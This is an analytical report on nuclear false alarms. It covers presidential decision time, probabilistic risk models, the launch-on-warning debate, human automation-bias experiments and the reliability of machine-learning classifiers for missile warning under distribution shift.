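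That range includes the estimate of Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, who wrote in The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes. Lewis, in the online timeline *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows 2 or 3 minutes at best to weigh the options. Both estimates are for a 30-minute flight, so they must differ in how much time they allot to steps other than weighing the options.

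Several steps are flexible. A president who acted before radar confirmation would gain 3 to 7 minutes but would have to trust one kind of sensor. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that they would normally bring in more senior people step by step, but would probably call the president at once in a massive surprise attack. A missile on a low, flat path would take longer to come into a radar's view, which would delay confirmation. Marsh calculates that a submarine firing from about 500 miles offshore could leave no time to decide.

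Sources disagree about how long a launch takes. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* gives two minutes for American ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. An aerospace company's study from the early 1970s had assumed 15 minutes for ICBMs, including 11 for the crews, but Blair told the National Security Archive that the crews needed three at most. A missile also has to get clear of its silo before incoming warheads explode nearby. RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, estimated in 1975 that Minutemen would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. On that estimate, if an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive, the president has 23 minutes from its launch to decide, slightly less than Marsh's deadline allows.

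Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to threaten silos, but they could reach Washington and the command posts. Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that if the president died before acting, it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor. A president could therefore feel pressure to decide even if the US missiles were safe. US submarines at sea reduce this pressure only if someone with authority survives to give them an order.

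### Modeling false alarms in a crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used a mathematical model of the warning and launch sequence and NORAD's published alarm data to estimate how often a false alarm would outlast the time available to decide. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning, which both superpowers seemed to expect to do in a serious crisis. Under launch on warning, they found about a 50 percent chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

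If officers need *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one is still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−w/y). The table applies this formula to a 30-day crisis and assumes that false alarms arrive as often as NORAD held conferences on possible threats in 1983, which was 255 a year by Marsh's figures, or about 21 in 30 days. The average resolution times are the low, middle and high values in a published appendix by Barrett and colleagues, who derived them from the 1980s work.

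| Average time to resolve an alarm | 20 minutes to decide | 10 minutes to decide | 5 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | practically 0 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 3.5 minutes | 7% | 70% | 99% |
| 6 minutes | 53% | 98% | over 99% |

Each cell gives the chance that at least one alarm outlasts the deadline. This is an illustration and does not reproduce the 1986 model, but it shows how easily a figure near 50 percent can fall to almost zero or rise to almost 100. The chance rises from 7 to 53 percent if officers take six minutes on average instead of three and a half, and nobody outside the military had good data on which average was right.

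Marsh had raised two objections to an earlier version of this work. That version treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, although officers called many of them to follow real Soviet test launches. It also assumed that retaliation would be automatic once an alarm outlasted the deadline, which leaves out the president's decision. The exponential distribution is also a problem because it allows a few alarms to last very long. Officers usually settle the status of a test missile as soon as they know its path, so a test is unlikely to remain ambiguous for 20 minutes.

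Marsh's own estimate has the opposite weakness. She assumed one serious false alarm a year and calculated the chance that a second would begin within 27 minutes of the first, leaving a three-minute overlap in which to launch. That chance is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, which implies a wait of about 19,500 years for such an overlap. This figure assumes a launch only after two kinds of sensor agree. If one kind were enough, the wait for a mistaken launch could be as short as a year, provided that the president chose to retaliate. Even with two kinds required, the wait would fall to about 100 years if just 1 percent of false alarms appeared on both.

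### An annual probability

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a mistaken warning. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. Here, a false alarm must occur and be serious enough to reach the leaders, who must then decide to launch. The model treats calm periods and crises separately and draws each uncertain input at random 10,000 times.

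In a crisis, an alarm can reach national leaders on less evidence. Blair wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. Intelligence would already point to an attack in a crisis, so a false alarm from either satellites or radars could be enough to produce such a warning. Barrett and colleagues build this into their model by letting a single unresolved alarm reach the leaders during a crisis.

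The median result was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 percent. About half of the average risk in the main case comes from assuming that leaders might believe such a warning. Many people would reject that assumption.

The model's inputs are less reliable than its calculation. The false-alarm rates come from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. The most likely value for the frequency of crises is one in 50 years, which in effect counts only the Cuban missile crisis. For the chance that leaders would launch during a crisis, the model gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 100 percent, because there were no past cases to base an estimate on.

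For calm periods, the model relies on the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, which Barrett and colleagues count as a case in which leaders considered a launch and decided against it. Their statistical rule assumes no prior knowledge of how likely leaders are to launch. After *n* decisions not to launch, it puts the average chance of launching the next time at 1/(*n* + 2), or one in three after 1995. But the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin. Without that case the rule gives one in two, so learning that the incident was less dangerous would raise the estimated chance of a launch. The rule supplies a probability when there are no data, but it cannot estimate how presidents behave.

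The same rule has an odd effect when sensors improve. If false alarms become rarer, there are also fewer past alarms that officers stopped, so the model assigns a lower probability to their stopping the next one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this offsets part of the benefit of better sensors.

They also check their result against history, but 37 years without such a war rule out only yearly probabilities above about 8 percent. They then compare it with an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from all causes. The two figures are close but not independent, because the model takes its frequency of crises from Hellman. Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that an in-depth analysis of this kind still needs significant research.

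The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for its absolute numbers. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing the same, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, because leaders would have longer to resolve each alarm. This result depends on decision times, which are better understood than presidents' intentions. But submarine locations are difficult to verify, and a country that expected no short-range attack would be more vulnerable to one.

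### Taking missiles off alert

Critics want to remove the option to launch within minutes. In 2000 George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, called it an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation", and Barack Obama also promised to end it. Neither ended it as president. Burr noted in 2001 that since 1996 Congress had barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that high alert raises the risk of a mistaken launch and has no appreciable security benefit. Wright adds that the American example encourages China to adopt high alert too.

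Defenders of launch on warning reply that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, for example, the consultant Peter Huessy argues that no American alarm has ever led to a missile attack conference. He also writes that the United States would ride out almost any attack before responding, since "our forces are postured so we can always wait". That claim does little to support keeping the option, because a country that can always wait loses little by removing its means of launching quickly.

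If launch on warning were ruled out, an enemy would know that the missiles would stay in their silos and could plan to destroy them there, which was Brown's concern in 1970. But the attacker would still face the submarines, so the extra deterrence from launch on warning matters only against a leader who would accept retaliation from the submarines but not from the submarines and silos together. That seems a narrow case to justify the risk, though American planners have considered it important for half a century.

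A more practical objection is that if both sides had taken their missiles off alert, either might rush to restore them in a crisis, and the other could take this for preparation to attack. Two retired generals, one American and one Russian, answered in 2015 that forces able to survive a first strike do not need to be rushed back onto alert. Common Dreams (2015) quotes their judgment that the risk of launch on warning "today far exceeds its value". The Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, had dismissed any danger in the 1995 alarm.

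Podvig's proposal avoids the race in another way. Each country would secretly take its missiles off alert for part of the time, so that an attacker could never be sure of finding them unready. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, doing this half the time in both countries roughly halves the risk. But the model assumes that nobody can launch by mistake during the off periods, so this result follows almost directly from the proposal. It is harder to judge whether either side could hide the change and whether leaders would keep to it when tension rose.

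### What governments have declared

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon wrote that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it for a credible response. In its November 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy, the Pentagon reaffirmed that only the president can order nuclear use. Neither document would prevent a president from launching on warning. Knight-Boyle writes that a president under severe time pressure might do so before data from the ground radars arrived.

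Russian policy is more explicit. The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 lists reliable information about ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies among the conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. The doctrine therefore permits launch on warning but does not require it. The National Security Archive reads Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strong evidence of a launch-on-warning posture, while Podvig has long doubted that Soviet commanders planned to depend on launching that way. The 2024 doctrine also covers attacks on important military sites if losing them would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Ukraine had struck Russian warning radars six months earlier, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

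China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, but that pledge leaves open whether it would wait for an incoming missile to explode before launching its own. In 2015 Wright saw signs that the Chinese military was moving toward launch on warning. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's forces described the shift as under way and used the Chinese term for it, "early warning counterstrike". That is an American assessment of a rival, and China has published too little to check it. Wright's warning applies whether or not the assessment is right. Faults in new warning systems show up in use, as they did in the Thule radar's first week, and in 1960 the United States had few missiles it could have launched in minutes.

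## How people judge automated warnings in controlled experiments

The false alarms between 1960 and 1995 are a poor sample for judging how reliable the people on duty were, because there were few of them, each was different, and nobody can rerun them. In an experiment, hundreds of volunteers can respond to the same warning while the researcher changes one thing at a time. But the volunteers do not face the prospect of nuclear war, which limits how well the results apply to a real command post.

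### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, separates two properties of an observer. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell an attack from harmless data. The threshold is how strong the evidence has to be before the observer reports an attack. Two officers with the same sensitivity can make very different mistakes if one of them has a lower threshold.

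Suppose an observer could sum up each case as one number for how threatening it looks. Harmless cases average 0, attacks average 3, and both scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The gap of 3 is the sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′. The observer reports an attack whenever the number is above the threshold:

| Threshold | Harmless cases reported as attacks | Attacks missed |
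|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 79% |

As with the sensors themselves, fewer false alarms mean more misses. Only greater sensitivity, from a better sensor or more time to look, can reduce both.

The threshold that does the least harm on average is d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, where d′ measures how well the observer can tell attacks from harmless events. β is the odds against an attack, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. Suppose d′ is 3, one case in 1,000 is an attack, and both mistakes are equally bad. Then β is about 1,000 and the best threshold is 3.8. An observer using that threshold misses 79 percent of attacks but makes the fewest mistakes overall, because attacks are so rare. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of attacks and the best threshold falls to 1.5.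 A false alarm does far less harm if bombers start their engines than if missiles launch, so each step of a response has its own best threshold.

### Rare events and frequent false alarms

People are bad at watching for things that hardly ever happen. During the Second World War the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he found that they missed more double steps after the first half hour. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. One explanation,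 from signal detection theory, is that people who rarely find anything may raise their threshold for reporting a target.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. For some students 25 percent of the alarms were real, for others 50 or 75 percent. Most students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. Responding less because many alarms are false is called false-alarm fatigue, or the cry-wolf effect. The operators who lost confidence in one of the 1958 Arctic radars reacted in much the same way.

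Answering only 75 percent of alarms because 75 percent are real is a poor strategy. If alarms with that record are worth answering, all of them are, because the person cannot tell which ones are false. NORAD's procedures removed the choice of which alarms to answer by requiring officers to confer whenever the data looked threatening, but they could not control what officers believed on the call.

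Every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union has been false, so an officer who disbelieved all of them would have been right every time. The alarms that ended well therefore do not show whether officers had good judgment or would have dismissed almost any warning. Settling this would require data on how the same officers reacted to realistic simulated attacks that they did not know were simulated, and no such data are public.

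### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong alert, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because no alert came. The danger in a false alarm is an error of commission. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

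Both relying on automated systems and overriding them have contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air-defense missile, that killed three people. The system's automated identification failed, and crews habitually relied on its automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

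Making a warning system more accurate does not solve the problem of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. As a system improves, its operators get less practice at catching its mistakes. A missile-warning system may encourage operators both to trust it too much and to dismiss its warnings, since its launch detections are usually correct but its attack warnings have so far all been false.

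Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use automated advice with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, judging by its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether the advice was right.

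Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably switched to the advised answer in nearly half of those rounds.

Reliance on AI advice rose and then fell with knowledge of AI. The researchers estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20 percent of the time when an AI advised them. The figure peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand.

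The pattern is plausible but modest, and its top end rests on only 25 participants, those who answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. The percentages also combine good and bad advice, though changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Most importantly, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to take advice from a well-tested system. Missile-warning officers are trained in their task, so they have more reason to trust their own reading of the data.

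### Tests on soldiers and cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible, and the civilians in 9 percent. Those are shares of all the easier rounds, including the ones with correct advice. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, based on a statistical model that allows for age, sex and practice scores.

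Training may explain some of this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. Skill is a less likely explanation, though, because practice scores did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, in 2022, and many more people have used AI since then, which could also explain part of the difference.

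Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The 45 percent figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had 1,180 easier rounds in total and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, because nobody could switch to a wrong answer unless the advice contradicted a right one.

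Better evidence of aversion comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The participants used a detailed replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust the system, especially when a strike would cause many civilian casualties, but distrusted it less when it explained its recommendations.

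This is mildly reassuring about nuclear weapons, where the casualties would be far higher. But an officer who declines to strike a target usually has another chance later. A president who receives a missile warning is told that waiting will also have serious consequences, which makes the advice much harder to refuse.

### Acting as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation of a president being warned of a missile attack. They named it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's launch codes. From September to December 2021 they ran it with Princeton students and with policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The journalist Julian Borger tried it and described it in the *Guardian*.

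*'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021) describes a scenario in which a siren interrupts the president in the Oval Office and an officer leads the way to an underground room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, probably aimed at the American ICBM silos, and that an attack would kill about two million Americans, while a Secret Service officer talks about evacuation. A general warns that the whole ICBM force will be lost if the president does not decide before a 15-minute clock runs out. Borger had 12 minutes and 44 seconds left when the general pointed to the clock.

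A military aide then lays out three options:

- Attack Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people.
- Attack a wider set of military targets, killing 10 to 25 million.
- Also attack industry and the Russian leadership, killing 30 to 45 million.

Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, the notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that about two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when someone warned them of a possible false alarm. Kütt had told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority chose one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond." Riles's later figure presumably covers more participants, but neither Riles nor Borger gives the number who took part, so its precision is unknown. Riles also says participants had seven minutes to decide, which may be the time left after the briefing.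 Either limit is consistent with the few minutes that analysts expect a real president to have.

Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project, which is a reason to check the results carefully. Other researchers may be able to do so, because Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

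The two-thirds figure does not show how many people would fall for a false alarm. The simulation ends before anyone learns whether the missiles are real, and participants hear that the sensors report them with high confidence, so some may have believed the warning and thought retaliation was right. More worrying, doubt made little difference to what participants did. Borger asked whether the warning could be a cyberattack, and the aides could not rule it out. He decided to wait until the first missiles had landed, but most participants did not. Weiner told him that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to choose an option just to get it over with.

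### The missing fourth option

None of the three options was to hold fire, though participants could still refuse if they thought of it themselves. In a later survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch." Many of them seem to have been people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente put the result more strongly in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, writing that most people choose some form of retaliation when they aren't offered the option of not launching.

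In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the decision researcher Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. According to Scientific American, some people who would otherwise have refused a strike chose one that killed 100,000 civilians when the options also included one that killed two million. Marketers call this the decoy effect. The scenario involved no missile warning or deadline, so the result is only indirect evidence about false alarms.

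These results make it harder to interpret the simulation as a measure of how willing people are to launch. Including waiting as a fourth option would probably have lowered the two-thirds figure. But if a real president's briefing also leaves out waiting, the omission makes the simulation more realistic. Weiner wants briefers to present waiting as prominently as the strikes, which would take little effort and no time from the decision.

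### What carries over to a real warning

Volunteers in a laboratory have no family at risk and no responsibility for the millions of people they say they would kill. The direction in which this biases the results is unclear. Higher stakes made the Israeli participants more cautious about a machine's advice, but the crew of the *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an airliner when they believed their own lives were in danger.

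The volunteers' lack of training matters more, especially when the results are applied to warning crews. Crews practice together, know which faults their equipment has, and follow a procedure for checking a report. In June 1980 SAC's officers could telephone NORAD and look at a second display, whereas people in the aircraft task had ten seconds with one picture. Experiments on untrained volunteers probably underestimate how well crews judge warnings. A president is much closer to an untrained volunteer. Borger reports that the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. A real president would have advisers on the line, but they might all be repeating the same assessment.

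People at the top of a chain of command get much of their opinion from those below, so the whole chain can share an error, just as sensors can. If each of three officers had the cadets' 8 percent chance of accepting a wrong warning and judged it independently, all three would accept it only about once in 2,000 times. If the second and third relied mostly on what the first told them, the chance would stay close to 8 percent. Doubts can also pass up the chain, as Petrov's did in 1983.

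The experiments therefore do not support the idea that a human in the chain is generally a dependable safeguard. Trained people still accepted wrong advice, though less often than untrained people, and most people who acted as president launched despite their doubts. The officers who caught false alarms in real incidents had information from outside the faulty system, or time for the warning to prove false. A person who has neither can only decide whether to trust the machine, and in these experiments that decision depended partly on how many options were on the list.

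## Unfamiliar natural signals and machine-learning classifiers

How much an officer should trust a warning depends partly on whether engineers designed the system for the kind of signal it has just received. In October 1960, a warning system gave a false alarm at moonrise because its engineers had not accounted for the moon. Software that learns from examples, instead of following rules that engineers write, has a related weakness because it is vulnerable to distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines this as a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. The weakness matters most for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as missile and not missile.

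*Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) uses RYAN, a Soviet program for predicting a Western nuclear attack, as a warning about machine learning. Blank says the program's predictions rested on false assumptions. Historians disagree about how close RYAN brought the superpowers to war in 1983. The moon alarm is a closer parallel to machine learning because it began with a sensor and a computer that put an echo in the wrong category, whereas RYAN weighed reports from intelligence officers.

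### Matching the alarms to forms of shift

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) separates three forms of shift. If *x* is what the sensor measures and *y* is the truth, such as attack or no attack, they are:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the chance of an attack given each input, P(*y*|*x*), does not.
- **Label shift:** attacks become more or less common, so P(*y*) changes, but attacks and harmless events each look the same as before.
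- **Concept shift:** the same input comes to mean something different, so P(*y*|*x*) changes.

The moon alarm is close to a covariate shift. The moon's echo was harmless both at Thule and in Trinidad, where the prototype had operated, but the moon stays in a radar fan far longer at Thule, so the computer there had to process far more of the echo. The many satellites in orbit by 1961 caused the same kind of shift after the radar had entered service.

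The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is a less clear example of an unfamiliar signal. Oko's designers had expected sunlight to cause trouble, but apparently not a reflection that the computer would count as five launches.

The Norwegian rocket is closer to a concept shift. Before 1995, a track like that over the Norwegian Sea would probably have come from a submarine-launched missile, but by then it could also have come from a research rocket. A better classifier could not have told the two apart early in the flight.

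The comparison is weakest for the 1967 solar storm. Noise from the sun degraded the radars, but no software is known to have reported missiles, and people made the mistaken guess.

Unlike these signals, a crisis would be an example of label shift, because an attack becomes more likely while the sensors stay the same. A threshold that suits peacetime would then no longer be appropriate.

### Where the comparison breaks down

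Engineers wrote the BMEWS computer's rules rather than having it learn them from data, so after the moon alarm they could work out why an echo had got through and build a filter for that one cause. They also knew how much the filter reduced the receivers' performance.

If a neural network made the same error, an engineer could not point to a faulty rule, because the network's behavior comes from a very large number of values that training adjusts together. Retraining the network on moon echoes would probably correct the error but might also change how it handled other inputs, so engineers would have to test it all over again.

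Errors in hand-written software can also be hard to trace, as with the 1979 alarm at Mount Hebo, so this contrast is easy to overstate.

A more important difference is that a learned model can fail on inputs that look ordinary. Anyone with the raw data could have seen that the moon was much too slow for a missile. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier confidently give a wrong answer. The moon set off the 1960 alarm by accident, but an enemy could search for such inputs on purpose.

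The best-known story about this kind of failure is probably false. In it, a neural network seems to recognize tanks in photographs but has learned an irrelevant difference between the pictures, such as the weather. The writer Gwern collected versions going back to 1992, found that they contradict each other, and traced the story's likely origin to a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Like the moon alarm, the tank story gained details as people retold it. Gwern thinks the problem is real but that the story exaggerates it, and recommends using documented cases instead.

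### Accuracy and confidence in recent experiments

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a neural network that predicts safety from images. The paper measured the network's performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.944 on familiar data but did much worse under each of four disturbances.

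If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the signal detection example, an AUROC can be converted into the sensitivity d′. It also gives the share of harmless cases the model would have to flag in order to catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones:

| Condition | AUROC | d′ | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0.944 | 2.2 | 17% |
| Blur | 0.774 | 1.1 | 59% |
| Bias | 0.763 | 1.0 | 61% |
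| Latency (delay) | 0.756 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Darkness | 0.676 | 0.6 | 74% |

The last two columns are a rough conversion, not results from the experiment. They show how a model that looks useful in testing can become nearly useless as an alarm when the images get darker.

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the model's confidence fell with it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that a related measure of error rose greatly when models trained on ordinary photographs (ImageNet) were tested on two unfamiliar collections, ImageNet-R and RxRx1.

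Better training can reduce the problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tested a new method on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, two sets of small images degraded by increasing amounts. At every level of degradation, the method had lower calibration error than most competing methods. The researchers also report good calibration for a language model, Llama3-8B, trained on one set of questions and tested on three others. But having lower error than most other methods doesn't establish that the remaining error would be acceptable in a warning system.

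These were mostly small models. The strongest models of 2026 were trained on a much wider range of data, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. That advantage may be smaller for missile warning, where the data are specialized and often secret.

### Noticing that a signal is unfamiliar

One safeguard is to have the system detect when an input is unlike its training data and pass it to a person. The simplest way is to treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. In the 2026 safety experiment, three versions of this approach scored at most 0.543 on average at telling disturbed inputs from normal ones, only slightly better than chance. Adjusting the model's confidence using a separate measure of how unusual the input was worked better. This method had the lowest calibration error in every disturbed condition, although its confidence was still off by about 12 percentage points on average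 on normal data.

One reason for the poor result is that a classifier trained to separate missiles from satellites learns which of the two an object resembles more, but not how to recognize an object that is neither. It may therefore confidently classify the moon as a missile. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broader argument of this kind against common out-of-distribution detection methods.

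Comparing several models' answers may work better than relying on one model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* examined a method called Agreement, which uses how often models give the same answers to predict how well they will do on unfamiliar data. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.979 with actual performance on RxRx1, where calibration was worst, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R. However, Agreement predicts which models will do well on a whole collection, not whether one answer is right. Models trained on the same data could also agree on the same wrong answer.

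Detecting a shift in distribution also takes time because it requires many samples. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* points out that one odd sample cannot establish that a distribution has changed. Spotting a single odd event is a different problem, called anomaly detection. The moon returned many echoes over a quarter of an hour, but an ICBM would be halfway through its flight by then.

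A shift detector is itself a warning system and can raise false alarms. Users ignore a system that raises too many, so *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a detector with a guaranteed limit on its false alarm rate.

Even a detector that identified every unfamiliar signal could not determine which ones were threats. The moon was unfamiliar to BMEWS in 1960, but the Soviet weapon that traveled partway around the Earth would have been unfamiliar too. Novelty is a good reason to have a person review a warning, but not to dismiss it.

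### A classifier without examples of attack

Real launches are plentiful, and the US Space Force has used them to develop a filter for false tracks. Sodders reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article from the Space Force's procurement arm, that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and get some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The software assesses each track using dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. A trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that it could have removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event.

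The first two figures together imply only about five real events a month. Hayes reports more than that in a single uneventful shift at Buckley, so the two sources probably count different things.

The trial's result also depends on how many of the tracks were real. If one in 1,200 was real, there were only about 83 real tracks, and losing none of 83 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3.5 percent. A larger share of real tracks would make the result much stronger, but Sodders gives only the total number of tracks. Losing a few missiles from an attack by hundreds would hardly matter, but a more serious risk is that the filter might discard every missile of a new type that was absent from its training data. John Stengel, an executive at Northrop Grumman, which is developing the software, told C4ISRNET that engineers have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they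 appear.

Nobody has data from a massive nuclear attack. Recent wars have provided data on salvos of conventional missiles, but not on hundreds of ICBMs rising at once while explosions disrupt the sensors. Engineers must therefore simulate such an attack, and a simulation contains only what they thought to include. A model could perform perfectly on simulated attacks and still encounter a distribution shift in the first real one. Testing can't rule this out, because the test attacks are simulated too.

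Training on simulated attacks also distorts a model's confidence. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it then reports an attack with 99.9 percent confidence. If only one event in 100,000 is really an attack, Bayes' rule puts the chance that this one is real at about 1 percent. If one in 1,000 is, the chance is 50 percent. Engineers can correct for this, but only by guessing how likely an attack is. Even if the 99.9 percent figure that Wright repeats for the moon alarm is accurate, an attack could still have been very unlikely.

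### What the Pentagon wants from AI

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), it would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports, and give alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The request covers systems in which an analyst takes part in each decision, systems that a person supervises, and fully automated ones.

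This request for missile-defense tools does not mean that AI is about to judge nuclear attacks, but the same sensors serve both purposes. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior American officers also see a key role for AI in controlling Golden Dome, the planned national missile-defense system. Space Systems Command, which aims to demonstrate interceptors in orbit by 2028, says defenses must use AI because new weapons are so fast and maneuverable. An interceptor meant to hit a missile while its motor is burning has only a few minutes, which leaves little time for anyone to check the warning.

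US Strategic Command has been more careful about using AI in nuclear decisions. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said AI would give the command an advantage in decision-making but stressed the need for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has said that AI will not replace people in key decisions but can flag signs of change long before an analyst would, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Correll also said the United States was not yet where it needed to be in adopting such technology.

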